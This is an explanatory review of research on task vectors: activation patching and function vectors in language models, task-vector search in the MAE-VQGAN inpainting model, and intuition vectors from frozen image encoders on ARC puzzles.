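# Task vectors in vision-language models and visual in-context learning

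## In-context learning, task vectors and the models involved

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to do a new task from examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Language models have this ability, as do many models that take images. A task vector is a set of numbers, recorded inside the network while it processes the examples, that encodes the task well enough to replace them. An experimenter can remove the examples from the prompt and insert the vector into the network, and the network can still do the task. Researchers described such vectors in text-only language models in 2023, and others have since looked for them in models that take images.

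Nearly all the networks discussed here are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates every token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. LLaMA 7B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

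Each layer contains a set of attention heads (32 of them in LLaMA 7B), which move information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Both write their results into the hidden state by addition. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the last token's hidden state at layer ℓ is

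h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + a(ℓ,2) + … + a(ℓ,J)

where m(ℓ) is the output of the feed-forward network and a(ℓ,j) the output of head j. Only heads carry information between tokens, so anything at the last position that derives from earlier text must have come through a head. And because the hidden state is a running sum, an experimenter can add a vector from outside as though it were the output of one more head. In language models attention also runs backwards only: a token can draw on the tokens before it and never on those after. The last token is therefore the one position from which the whole prompt is within reach.

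Given the prompt "Greece → Athens, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →", a capable model continues with "Rome", though nothing in the prompt names the relation between a country and its capital. The two complete pairs are demonstrations, or shots, and "Italy" is the query. Without the demonstrations, only the zero-shot prompt "Italy →" remains, and "Europe" or "pasta" would be equally sensible continuations. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reports that LLaMA 7B answered 28% of country–capital queries correctly without demonstrations and 80% with them. The demonstrations therefore supply information that the bare query lacks, and the question is where in the network that information ends up and in what form.

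### Overwriting one hidden state

Hendel and colleagues tested about the simplest answer available, which is that the whole task sits in the hidden state of a single token, the final arrow, at a single middle layer. Write T([S, x]) for the model's output on demonstrations S followed by query x. Their hypothesis is that

T([S, x]) ≈ f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

so that the lower layers compress the demonstrations into a vector θ, and the upper layers apply θ to the query. An ordinary run cannot test this. The lower layers have access to the query as well, so θ might contain part of the answer, and the upper layers can still reach back to the demonstrations, so θ might be idle.

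Running the model twice avoids both problems. The first prompt contains the demonstrations and a dummy query, such as "Greece → Athens, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", and the experimenter records the hidden state of the last arrow after layer L. The second prompt is just "Italy →". When the computation reaches layer L, the experimenter replaces the arrow's hidden state with the recorded vector, which cannot contain anything about Italy, and lets the remaining layers finish. Changing an activation mid-run like this is called patching. The replacement erases whatever the arrow's position had gathered about Italy, but the later layers can retrieve it from the position of "Italy" itself. If the model outputs "Rome", it got the task from the vector and the country from the prompt.

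With LLaMA 7B, patching produced the correct answer 82% of the time, as often as the full prompt did. Over 18 tasks and seven open models, patching kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of in-context learning, while the bare prompt reached 10 to 20%. Some individual results were much worse than these averages. Compared with the full prompt, patching lowered accuracy from 82% to 58% for Pythia 12B on capitals, and from 76% to 26% for the smaller Pythia 2.8B on translating English words into Spanish. Accuracy also depended on the layer L, which Hendel and colleagues chose using held-out examples. It peaked at a similar intermediate layer in models of quite different depth.

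Hendel and colleagues tested whether θ represents the task itself or just reflects the particular examples in the prompt, such as the countries. They made 50 vectors per task from different demonstrations and dummy queries, and the vectors clustered by task. In a stricter test, they kept demonstrations of one task in the prompt (give the last letter of a list) and patched in the vector for another (give the first letter). The output followed the vector in 78% of cases. They acknowledge as a limitation that these experiments covered only simple tasks with one-token answers.

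### Summing the outputs of a few attention heads

Todd and colleagues, working at the same time, started from nearly the same observation. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many prompts for a task and added the average to a zero-shot run. Over six tasks, this raised the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J only from 5.5% to 9.5%. A hidden state is the sum of everything the layers have added so far, most of which is unrelated to the task, so they looked for the few attention heads that carry the task information.

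They use causal mediation analysis, which means breaking a process and then repairing one part at a time to see which repair restores the result. Here is how it works on the capitals example.

1. Run the model on many intact prompts for the task and average each head's output at the last token. This gives one vector per head, its typical output when the task is "country to capital".
2. Corrupt a prompt by shuffling the answers: "Greece → Tokyo, Japan → Lima, Peru → Athens, Italy →". The format survives, the relation does not, and the probability of "Rome" drops.
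3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one head with its average from step 1. Note how far the probability of "Rome" recovers.

The recovery is that head's causal indirect effect on that prompt:

effect = P("Rome", with the head restored) − P("Rome", without)

If restoring a head raised the probability from a hypothetical 0.05 to 0.20, the effect would be 0.15. Todd and colleagues measured this effect for every head on 25 corrupted prompts for each of 18 tasks. A head's mean effect across all the tasks is its average indirect effect. Because the mean covers all the tasks, the same list of heads is used for each one, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks.

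GPT-J has 448 heads, and the ten with the highest scores were enough for most purposes. They lie mainly in the early-middle layers and attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations ("Athens", "Tokyo"). The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. Todd and colleagues added it to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way up the network. This raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy over the six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and accuracy on country–capital alone reached 83.2%. That figure is not directly comparable to the 82% of Hendel and colleagues, because Todd and colleagues scored only queries that the model already answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so their percentages measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

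The country–capital vector seems to do more than make the names of capitals likelier. It does decode to words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", but when Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that decode to the same distribution over the full vocabulary, these reached only 29% on capitals. Antonyms are also evidence against a fixed shift in word space. If a shift v took "big" to "small" and also "small" to "big", then 2v would have to be zero, and so would v. Yet one antonym vector works in both directions. It also stops working when added in the last layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in later layers and does not itself contain the answer.

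The two methods also intervene differently. Hendel and colleagues replace a hidden state, which removes any competing signal at that position but means the upper layers must gather information about the query again. Todd and colleagues add a vector to the hidden state, h′ = h + v, which preserves what the position had already gathered about the query. (They do replace individual heads' outputs, but only while measuring which heads matter.) With addition, the vector's size matters as well as its direction, because a vector that is too small has no effect and one that is too large overwhelms the existing content.

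"Task vector" also has an older meaning that readers can easily come across. Ilharco and colleagues coined the term for the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task and its original weights. This difference is a direction in weight space with as many numbers as the model has parameters, often billions. Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused the name for a vector of activations, which has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B. Later papers, such as *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026), have to specify which meaning they use. Here the term always refers to activations.

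### How images enter the model

The model divides an image into square patches of pixels, which serve as its tokens. In the experiments in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), each patch is 14 pixels square, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 16-by-16 grid of 256 tokens. An image of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. The model then converts each patch into a vector of the same length as the vectors for text, so that both can go in one sequence.

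*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini et al., 2025) distinguishes two designs by where image and text first interact. A late-fusion model has a separate vision encoder, typically a transformer trained separately on images, which processes image patches before they are combined with text. A small adapter then converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can use. An early-fusion model has almost no image-specific parameters. A single linear map turns raw patches into vectors, and one transformer processes patches and words together from its first layer.

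*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025) uses three models that recur in this field and illustrate the split between late and early fusion. LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 are late-fusion models, built on the language models Vicuna and Mistral respectively, while Mantis-Fuyu is an early-fusion model. These labels vary across the literature. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classes LLaVA as "early fusion" and uses "native fusion" for designs without a separate encoder.

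The distinction between late and early fusion matters for task vectors because a late-fusion model contains a language model that could learn from text demonstrations before the encoder was attached. A task vector found in a late-fusion model may therefore be inherited from that language model. An early-fusion model trained on text and images from scratch has no earlier language model to inherit from, so finding the same task vector in both designs is stronger evidence than finding it in two models of the same design. According to Brown and colleagues, most models still use late fusion with a pretrained encoder, although some recent ones train the encoder from scratch or omit it.

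### Why images make the search harder

Both text methods rely on knowing which token to examine. The prompt ends in an arrow or a colon and the answer comes next, so the last token is the natural place to look for the task. Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding Visual Task Vectors* that there is no such obvious place in visual prompting, where the model is given an input–output pair of images and fills in the output for a query image. The model they studied does not process its tokens in sequence, so there is no last one, and the answer is an image spread over many patches. Any of these patches might hold the task, or several might hold it jointly. The text methods try one intervention at a time, so they cannot detect activations that work only in combination.

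A vision-language model that writes its answer as text does have a last token, but its prompts can be very long. "Greece → Athens" takes a handful of tokens. If a picture of the Greek flag replaces the word "Greece" and takes 256 tokens, a prompt with a hundred demonstrations holds 25,600 image tokens before the query, or 102,400 at the higher resolution. This can exceed what a model accepts, a problem that *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2024) addresses through compression. Longer prompts also increase the compute needed for the search. Causal mediation on GPT-J, with 448 heads, 18 tasks and 25 corrupted prompts per task, takes about 200,000 patched runs. That is manageable with ten-shot prompts made of single words, but much less so when each shot contains an image.

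Researchers have not agreed on where task vectors are located in text models, so work on images cannot borrow a location from them. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested both 2023 methods on newer open models, and the results favour neither. On a translation task with Llama 3.1 8B, the function vector reached 64% and the overwritten hidden state 53%. With Qwen3 4B, the function vector scored zero and the hidden state 44%. Both did badly when the task was to reverse the input. With Qwen3 8B they scored 21% and 9%, compared with 67% for a prompt with eight demonstrations.

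Xiong and colleagues attribute much of this to looking in fixed places. Their method records the effect of the demonstrations at every layer and for every kind of token, then replays it by rescaling each head's output and adding what the demonstrations contributed. It reached 60% on reversal with the same model. They then removed one kind of token at a time, using Qwen3 4B. For translation, only the fixed parts of the prompt (the equivalent of the arrow) mattered. For reversal, leaving out the query's tokens cut accuracy from 39% to 9%. For deleting duplicates, the important tokens were those the model generated as its answer, and leaving them out cut accuracy from 17% to 2%.

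The evidence against fixed locations is not conclusive, though. On the same duplicates task with Qwen3 8B, the function vector, taken from its usual few heads, scored 57%. That is not far below the 66% of the method that covers every position, while the overwritten hidden state scored 9%. The best location seems to depend on the combination of task and model, which is a good reason to search an image model afresh instead of reusing a location that worked for text.

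## Finding task vectors in an image-inpainting model

Hojel and colleagues ran a new search for task vectors in MAE-VQGAN, a model that neither takes in nor produces text. It only does inpainting, which means filling in missing parts of an image.

### Prompting with a hole in a picture

*Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting* (Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the model and the way to prompt it. To have the model separate an object from its background, the experimenter builds an image from a two-by-two grid. The top row holds a photo of a dog and its silhouette in white on black. The bottom row holds the query, a photo of another dog, and a blank cell for the model to fill. If the model has extracted the relation between the top two cells, it draws the second dog's silhouette. If the top row holds a grey photo and its coloured original, the same model should colour the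 query.

The whole picture is 224 pixels square and each patch is 16 pixels square, so every cell holds 49 patches. A 24-layer transformer encoder processes only the visible patches. An 8-layer decoder then takes the encoder's output and placeholder tokens for the blank cell. For each placeholder, it assigns a probability to every entry in a codebook, a fixed vocabulary of small image pieces. The model picks the most likely entry for each patch, and a separate network turns the entries into pixels.

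Bar and colleagues trained the model to predict randomly hidden image patches. Most of the ability came from the choice of training images. They collected 88,645 figures from computer vision papers, many of which show photos beside their processed versions. Segmentation is usually measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true silhouettes divided by the area covered by either. A perfect score is 1. On the four splits of Pascal-5i, a standard dataset, the model scored between 0.02 and 0.07 after training on ordinary photos alone, and between 0.24 and 0.30 after training on the figures. The ability is real but modest, since copying the example's silhouette into the blank scored between 0.13 and 0.18.

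### Visual in-context learning in 2026

Several larger models have followed, and most of them use the example less than MAE-VQGAN does. In *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six models with one example each on 106 combinations of 12 tasks and 14 datasets, with images ranging from retinal scans to underwater photographs. They conclude that most of these are multi-task models in which the example, or even just the look of the query, selects a task from training. The model then does that task in its trained format. Painter, a model trained on a curated set of vision tasks, produced grey depth maps of indoor scenes when the example called for colour, because it had learned depth estimation on the same dataset. It also brightened dark medical images when the example called for removing noise.

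The exceptions were MAE-VQGAN and SD-VICL, which modifies the attention of the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce in-context learning without training. Only these two used the segmentation colours shown in the example, and only they beat the baseline of copying the example's output. Halady and colleagues credit MAE-VQGAN's messy training figures. They argue that because the figures had no fixed layout, the model had to learn which parts of a figure correspond, whereas models trained on regular grids could take a shortcut. This is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and they did not retrain any of them to check.

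MAE-VQGAN is not a strong model overall. It ranked fourth of the six models, and SD-VICL ranked first. On depth estimation, it copied the example's colour scheme but got the depths wrong, and its error on indoor scenes was larger than the copying baseline's (1.75 against 1.60). No model could rotate an image by 90 degrees, but MAE-VQGAN was the only one that had some success at mirroring an image.

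A second paper from the same group in Karlsruhe supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Model Size*, Khatri, Landgraf and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a million parameters and compared it with models up to 7,000 times larger. The small model outperformed them at removing rain and detecting edges, both of which it had been trained on, but failed when the output format changed. The larger models had the same weakness. LVM, with 7 billion parameters, had learned to draw black edges on white. Its F1 score for edges was 0.08 when the example showed white edges on black, and 0.23 when the example matched its training. *Show Me Examples* (2026) reported in July that the largest commercial systems still failed its test of inferring a visual concept from a set of example images.

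All this makes MAE-VQGAN a better subject for a task-vector search than its age suggests. In a model that only selects among tasks it was trained on, a "task vector" might just encode which task was selected.

### Averaging the activations and scoring them

Hojel and colleagues used four tasks, all made from Pascal-5i photos. One was segmentation. In the other three, the model had to restore a photo after they halved its brightness (low-light enhancement), removed its colour (colorization) or blacked out a square (inpainting, here as a task in its own right).

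Like Todd and colleagues, they average each head's output over many prompts for a task, but they keep a separate average for each token. A position i is a combination of layer, head and token. If h(i) is the activation there, the average for task j is

μ(i, j) = mean of h(i) over prompts for task j

Hojel and colleagues used 100 complete grids from the training set as prompts and made sure that one-shot prompting worked reasonably well on them. They kept only the positions that remain when the example is removed: the query's 49 patches, the 49 placeholders, and an extra token, CLS, that doesn't belong to any patch.

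Which of these averages carry the task? An activation that encodes the task should change from one task to another and stay much the same within a task. Their "taskness" score puts this as a ratio:

ρ(i) = Σₑ Var(h(i)[e] over all tasks) / [ (1/n) Σⱼ Σₑ Var(h(i)[e] within task j) ]

Here e runs over the components of the activation, and n is the number of tasks. For example, suppose an activation has a single component that is always near 5 for segmentation and near −5 for colorization. Its variance over both tasks is about 25 and its variance within each is close to zero, so the ratio is very large. An activation that tracks the content of the photo varies as much within a task as across tasks, so its ratio is about 1.

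With equal numbers of prompts per task, the ratio is at least 1, because the pooled variance includes the variance within tasks. But the published scores for individual heads range from 0.02 to 2.17, so they must be on a different scale. Perhaps they are the ratio minus one, which would leave the ranking of positions unchanged.

High-scoring heads show visible grouping by task. The silhouette score measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The top-ranked head, which is in the decoder, had a silhouette score of 0.36, indicating clear but far from perfect grouping. The two lowest-ranked heads had slightly negative scores.

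It is less clear what the groups reflect. Hojel and colleagues point out that an activation recording the colour histogram would also score high, since silhouettes, unlike photos, are black and white. Their choice of tasks makes the problem worse than that example suggests, because the query alone is almost enough to identify the task. Colorization queries are grey, low-light enhancement queries are dark, and inpainting queries contain a black square. A head that registered only the query's brightness and colour would separate most of the tasks without using the example.

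The score was also poor for choosing single positions. When Hojel and colleagues inserted the averages at the highest-scoring positions, segmentation reached 0.150, slightly worse than the 0.170 from random positions. The score was more useful for choosing layers. A greedy search over the 17 top-scoring layers reached 0.320, compared with 0.090 for random layers, although the two hardly differed on colorization. Hojel and colleagues treat the score mainly as a source of intuition, and their main method does not use it, so the doubt about colour does not directly apply to the patching results.

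### Searching over sets of positions

The model has 32 layers with 16 heads each, or 512 heads. Each head can be patched or left alone, so there are 2^512 possible subsets, about 10^154. Causal mediation avoids searching all of them by testing one head at a time, but it misses effects that depend on combinations of heads.

Hojel and colleagues replace every yes-or-no choice with a probability. Each position gets an adjustable number θ(i), and the position is patched with probability σ(θ(i)), where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Drawing once for every position produces a set z of positions. The experimenter gives the model the query without any example, overwrites the activations in z with the task's averages, and compares the output with the correct answer. The aim is to find the θ that minimises the expected loss

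J(θ) = Σ_z p(z) · loss(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the set z. Ordinary backpropagation cannot adjust θ, because a yes-or-no draw has no slope. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, gets round this with the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p:

∇J = Σ_z loss(z) · ∇p(z) = Σ_z p(z) · loss(z) · ∇log p(z) = E[ loss(z) · ∇log p(z) ]

The last expression is an average over random draws, so the experimenter can estimate it by drawing some sets, running the model on each and averaging. This doesn't require passing a gradient through the model.

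For a yes-or-no variable the derivative of log p(z) with respect to θ(i) is 1 − σ(θ(i)) if the position was drawn and −σ(θ(i)) if it was not. Substituting this in gives a formula that is easier to interpret:

∂J/∂θ(i) = σ(θ(i)) · (1 − σ(θ(i))) · [average loss with i patched − average loss without]

Every θ(i) starts at −1, which gives a 27% probability of patching that position. If the loss averages 0.4 with the position patched and 0.8 without, the derivative is 0.27 × 0.73 × (−0.4), or about −0.08, so gradient descent raises θ(i).

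Those averages are taken over random choices at all the other positions, so the method can find heads that work only in combination. Suppose two heads help only when both are patched. Testing each one alone would show no benefit. If each is patched with probability 27%, both are patched in about 7% of draws, and those draws lower the average loss for both heads. Their probabilities then rise, so the pair is drawn more often and the signal gets stronger. The search is still not guaranteed to end at the best set.

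Treating every token separately would mean about 32,000 choices. The taskness scores were fairly uniform within a cell of the grid, so Hojel and colleagues also tried grouping each head's tokens into CLS, the query's cell and the blank cell. The encoder has no tokens for the blank cell, so the total is 24 × 16 × 2 + 8 × 16 × 3 = 1,152 choices. This is still more than 512, because a head can now be patched in one cell but not another.

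Each step used 10 labelled images with 32 draws per image, or 320 runs of the model. A 600-step search therefore took 192,000 runs, about as many as causal mediation needed for GPT-J. They evaluated the current state every 50 steps and kept the best of these states. They call the data used for this choice a "held-out test set", but also write that they used only training images to find task vectors. The set was therefore presumably separate from the images used for the final results.

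### What patching achieved

The table gives the main results, averaged over the four splits of the dataset, with standard deviations across splits for the first two rows. Segmentation is measured in mIoU (higher is better), and the other columns give mean squared error (lower is better).

| Method | Segmentation | Low light | Colorization | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt, no patching | 0.338 ± 0.033 | 0.685 ± 0.032 | 0.618 ± 0.027 | 0.550 ± 0.042 |
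| REINFORCE, separate positions for each task | 0.353 ± 0.028 | 0.458 ± 0.032 | 0.453 ± 0.036 | 0.480 ± 0.022 |
| REINFORCE, same positions for all tasks | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |
| Greedy search for each task | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| Causal mediation for each task | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Random positions | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |

With no example in the prompt, the patched model did about as well as the prompted model on segmentation and better on the other three tasks. Its error was a third lower for low light, 27% lower for colorization and 13% lower for inpainting. The segmentation gain of 0.015 is within one standard deviation and depends on how the tokens are grouped for patching. The second row reports the better grouping for each task, which for segmentation was the fine-grained one. With the three groups per head, segmentation scored 0.338,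 the same as with the prompt.

Causal mediation did much worse, but this was a rough version that took the 25% of activations with the highest individual effects. The greedy search is a more informative comparison. It starts from the best of 100 random sets and flips one choice at a time, keeping any flip that helps. It came close to REINFORCE on segmentation, so most of REINFORCE's advantage over causal mediation on that task seems to come from evaluating positions as sets rather than from the choice of search algorithm.

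Hojel and colleagues' search also outperformed causal mediation on text. On the language model Llama 2 7B, the search reached 95% accuracy at naming a country's capital, compared with 83% for causal mediation, and 86% at naming the country of a landmark, compared with 69%. The search's results on both tasks are close to what the model achieved with ten examples in its prompt.

The random-position control used the same averaged activations and the same number of patches as the searched version, so its failure shows that the location of the patches matters. However, the control is a weak baseline. Its errors were four or five times those of the prompted model, which suggests that random patches break the model and that almost any careful choice of positions would do better.

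The control also does not show that the inserted averages encode the task. The search uses the correct answers to set more than a thousand switches, which makes it a small training procedure. It might find a setting that makes the model produce silhouettes for reasons that have little to do with what the averages encode. A direct test would repeat the search with averages from a different task, or from all tasks pooled, and see whether the search fails. Hojel and colleagues do not report such a test.

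The multi-task version comes closest to showing that the inserted averages themselves carry task information. It uses one set of positions for all tasks, chosen using two images from each of the four tasks and two from a fifth task, copying the query unchanged. Because the positions are fixed, only the inserted averages and the appearance of the query can determine which task the model does. In segmentation, the query is an ordinary photo, as it is in copying, so its appearance doesn't identify the task. The model still scored 0.325 on segmentation, which is good evidence that the averages do carry task information.

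### Where the useful positions are

In the language models of the previous section, a few heads at the last token were often enough. Hojel and colleagues conclude that in MAE-VQGAN the task is spread through both encoder and decoder, but their segmentation results support a weaker claim. Patching only the encoder scored about 0.13, only the decoder 0.31, and both 0.325, so the decoder alone achieved nearly the full score. The encoder mattered more with the greedy search, where the decoder alone reached 0.26 and the two together 0.32. One likely reason the decoder matters so much is that only it has tokens for the blank cell, so patching it can act directly on the image patches that become the answer.

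The choice of tokens within a head also matters. When the search had to patch a head at all its tokens or none, segmentation dropped to about 0.25 and the error on low light doubled to 0.942. Patching every token also overwrites what the head had computed about the current query, which would explain the worse results. Patching single tokens worked slightly better than patching whole cells on segmentation and colorization, and slightly worse on the other two tasks.

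The supplement to the paper also tests whether task vectors can be added and subtracted. To segment a photo with a square missing, Hojel and colleagues combined three sets of averages at the multi-task positions:

combined = inpainting + segmentation − copying

The subtraction is meant to remove what the first two vectors have in common, such as the general task of filling the blank cell to match the query. The combined vectors left fewer holes in the silhouettes than segmentation vectors alone. The only evidence for this is sample images, without a score, so the result is promising but preliminary. A test on X-ray images has the same limitation. In that test, vectors taken from everyday photos still brightened and repaired the picture, with some blurring.

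### Does patching beat prompting?

Hojel and colleagues write that task vectors guide the model to better performance than the original prompts. The table shows this, but the patched model had much more help. The prompted model got one labelled example, picked without regard to the query. The patched model had averages from 100 prompts, each with its own example, and positions tuned on 10 more labelled images using the task's own loss. For three of the four tasks, that loss is also the measure on which the patched model scored better.

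One arbitrary example is also a weak prompt. Bar and colleagues found that segmentation improved as they added more examples to the grid. Even with a single example, arranging the cells vertically instead of horizontally raised the score from 0.272 to 0.316, three times the gain from patching on this task.

*PromptHub* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a table comparing task vectors with other ways of improving MAE-VQGAN's prompts for segmentation. A random example scored 0.276. Choosing an example similar to the query raised the score to between 0.336 and 0.358, depending on the method. Adding a learned border to the prompt gave 0.431, and fusing 16 examples into one learned prompt gave 0.478. The table lists task vectors at 0.335, although the scores for the four splits in the same row average 0.350. Either score is about level with choosing a similar example and well below the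 learned prompts.

This comparison is rough as well. The learned prompts were trained on a whole dataset, while the search for the vectors used 10 images. The score for a random example is also lower than the 0.338 that Hojel and colleagues measured, so the experiments behind the table probably differ in setup.

On the other three tasks the advantage over one-shot prompting is larger, but mean squared error is a questionable measure of it. Khatri and colleagues found that returning the grey query unchanged gave half the error of LVM on colorization, although LVM did colour the image. Squared error penalises vivid but wrong colours more than missing ones. A search that minimises it can therefore favour washed-out results, and Hojel and colleagues do report that some of their images look muted or blurry. They also describe the prompted model adding bright colours in the low-light task, probably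 because one example left it unclear what to do. Some of the measured gain may be a real reduction in ambiguity and some a preference for safe colours, and squared error can't distinguish between them.

Putting the example back into the patched run made little difference. Segmentation went from 0.353 to 0.346, low light and colorization got slightly worse, and inpainting improved from 0.480 to 0.454. The vectors seem to supply most of what the model can get from one example. This fits the task vector hypothesis, which requires patching to work without the example but not to give better results.

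Dropping the example also saves computation, because the encoder processes 49 patches instead of 147. Hojel and colleagues put the saving at 22.5% of the operations in a forward pass, not counting the search. The search takes 192,000 runs per task, so the method saves computation overall only after roughly 660,000 queries.

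## Task directions in frozen image encoders

MAE-VQGAN learned from figures in which related images appear side by side, which gave it practice at relating an example to its answer. A compact task representation might depend on such practice, or any good image encoder might contain one. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, tested this with two encoders that process one image at a time and never see an input together with its output. DINOv3 learned to give matching representations to different views of the same image, and MAE learned to reconstruct hidden patches, both without text. Haim and McNamee kept both encoders frozen, leaving their weights unchanged. Each encoder turns an image into 1,024 numbers, read in most tests from the CLS token after the 17th of 24 layers.

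### One puzzle, worked through

The tasks come from ARC, a collection of puzzles by the researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that all follow the same unstated rule. The solver must work out the rule and produce the output for a new input, with every cell correct. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. ARC has two versions with static grids, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2.

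Suppose the rule is to turn the largest blue shape red. For K demonstration pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and an encoder E, Haim and McNamee compute

v = (1/K) Σᵢ [ E(yᵢ) − E(xᵢ) ]

and call v an intuition vector. Pretend that E produces three numbers instead of 1,024, and that there are two demonstrations:

- E(x₁) = (2, 5, 1) and E(y₁) = (4, 4, 1), a difference of (2, −1, 0)
- E(x₂) = (0, 3, 6) and E(y₂) = (4, 2, 6), a difference of (4, −1, 0)

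The average is v = (3, −1, 0). If the new input has the embedding (1, 7, 2), adding v gives (4, 6, 2), and the embedding of the correct output should be near that point. The subtraction cancels what an input and its output have in common, such as the number and position of the shapes, and leaves the change.

In this example, the vector can encode that some blue turns red, but not which shape is largest in the new grid, because the vector was computed without any information about that grid.

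### Recognising a task from a single pair

If these differences encode the rule, pairs from the same puzzle should give similar vectors. Haim and McNamee used a program to generate 500 new pairs for each of 794 ARC puzzles. They computed the difference for every pair and averaged the differences within each puzzle. They then assigned each pair to the puzzle with the nearest average, leaving that pair out when computing the averages.

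DINOv3 identified the correct task 87.2% of the time and MAE 86.9%, compared with 0.13% for random guessing. Two controls without any training also scored well above chance. Raw pixels, randomly compressed to 1,024 numbers, reached 43.9%, and an untrained network with DINOv3's architecture reached 38.3%. The trained encoders scored about 26 to 28% at their earliest layer and improved with depth, while the untrained network's accuracy stayed about the same across layers.

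Many ARC rules involve particular colours, so the vectors might have mostly recorded which colours appear. To test this, Haim and McNamee recoloured each test pair, applying the same shuffle of the nine non-black colours to input and output. Accuracy dropped to between 58% and 60% for the trained encoders. Some of that drop came from a mismatch with the reference pairs, which still had their original colours. When they also gave every reference pair its own random recolouring, so that colour no longer carried any information about the task, accuracy recovered to between 75.5% and 77.5%. The controls recovered by less than three points and stayed far below the trained encoders. Most of the original accuracy therefore doesn't depend on colour, which accounts for about ten points.

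Rotation and reflection mattered even less. When each test pair had an orientation that none of its task's reference pairs had, the trained encoders still scored about 84%, compared with 25 to 33% for the controls. This suggests that the vectors carry little information about direction, which is a limitation because some rules differ only in direction, such as "move everything left" and "move everything up". When Haim and McNamee later used the vectors to generate answers, they had to supply the orientation separately.

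These controls compare ways of encoding a pair, but they do not rule out the possibility that the vectors reflect a task's visual appearance. All the pairs for a task come from the same generator and may share features such as a typical grid size or amount of clutter. Subtraction removes only some of this similarity, and a task whose output is always a tiny grid would stand out whatever its rule. Classifying the inputs alone would measure how much the shared appearance contributes, but Haim and McNamee do not report that test. The 87% is therefore better evidence that the vectors identify the puzzle than that they encode its rule.

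The grids are also artificial. The only test on photographs involved concepts rather than transformations. The task was to assign a new photo to one of two sets that differ in some concept, and DINOv3 scored 58.2%, where chance is 50%.

### Finding the right output

A more direct check is to measure the angle between v, computed from the demonstrations, and the change from the new input to its correct output. The two pointed in roughly the same direction, and the untrained networks did just as well as the trained encoders. The angle was between 34° and 55° for the trained encoders and between 33° and 56° for the untrained networks. In the trained encoders, vectors from different tasks were close to perpendicular.

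Alignment proves little because colour counts alone can produce it. In one of the untrained controls, at the resolution where each patch covers exactly one cell, the embedding is a linear function of how many cells have each colour. If every demonstration turns some blue cells red, the counts change in the same direction each time, so the vectors align even though the embedding carries no information about shape.

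Shuffling the cells of the correct output separates the two explanations, because it preserves the grid's size and colour counts but destroys the arrangement. It increased the angle by 15° to 19° for the trained encoders, 5° to 7° for the untrained networks, and less than 5° for pixels, so training does add sensitivity to how the cells are arranged.

Haim and McNamee then added v to the embedding of the new input and looked for the nearest of all the outputs in the dataset. On ARC-AGI-1, which had 1,782 candidates, the nearest output was correct 61 to 63% of the time with the trained encoders, about 31 points more than without v. Adding v raised accuracy by about 16 points for the untrained networks and 4 for pixels.

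The gain somewhat overstates the trained encoders' advantage, because they started from a lower baseline. An ARC output often looks much like its input, so using pixels alone gave the right answer 48% of the time before a vector was added. Haim and McNamee had also chosen the layer using these same queries. In a larger test with the layer fixed in advance and 368,442 candidates, adding v again helped the trained encoders most, by 17 and 21 points compared with 8 or fewer for the controls, but pixels reached about the same final accuracy as the trained encoders. When the wrong candidates were copies of the answer with at least 5% of the cells recoloured, which made overlap with the input less useful, pixels scored 11 to 22 points below DINOv3's intermediate layers.

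### Generating an answer from the vector

Retrieval needs a list of candidates that includes the answer. Producing the answer from scratch is harder, and a fixed direction is not enough to do it. Haim and McNamee found that, on grids with a few coloured cells, the vector for moving one cell depends on what surrounds it. With five other cells of the same colour present, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.24 with the vector for the same move on an otherwise empty grid (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

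They therefore trained a diffusion model to combine the vector with the query. The model refines random noise into one DINOv3 patch vector for each cell, and a separate decoder turns these vectors into colours. The decoder reconstructs 99.6% of grids exactly, so nearly all errors come from the diffusion model.

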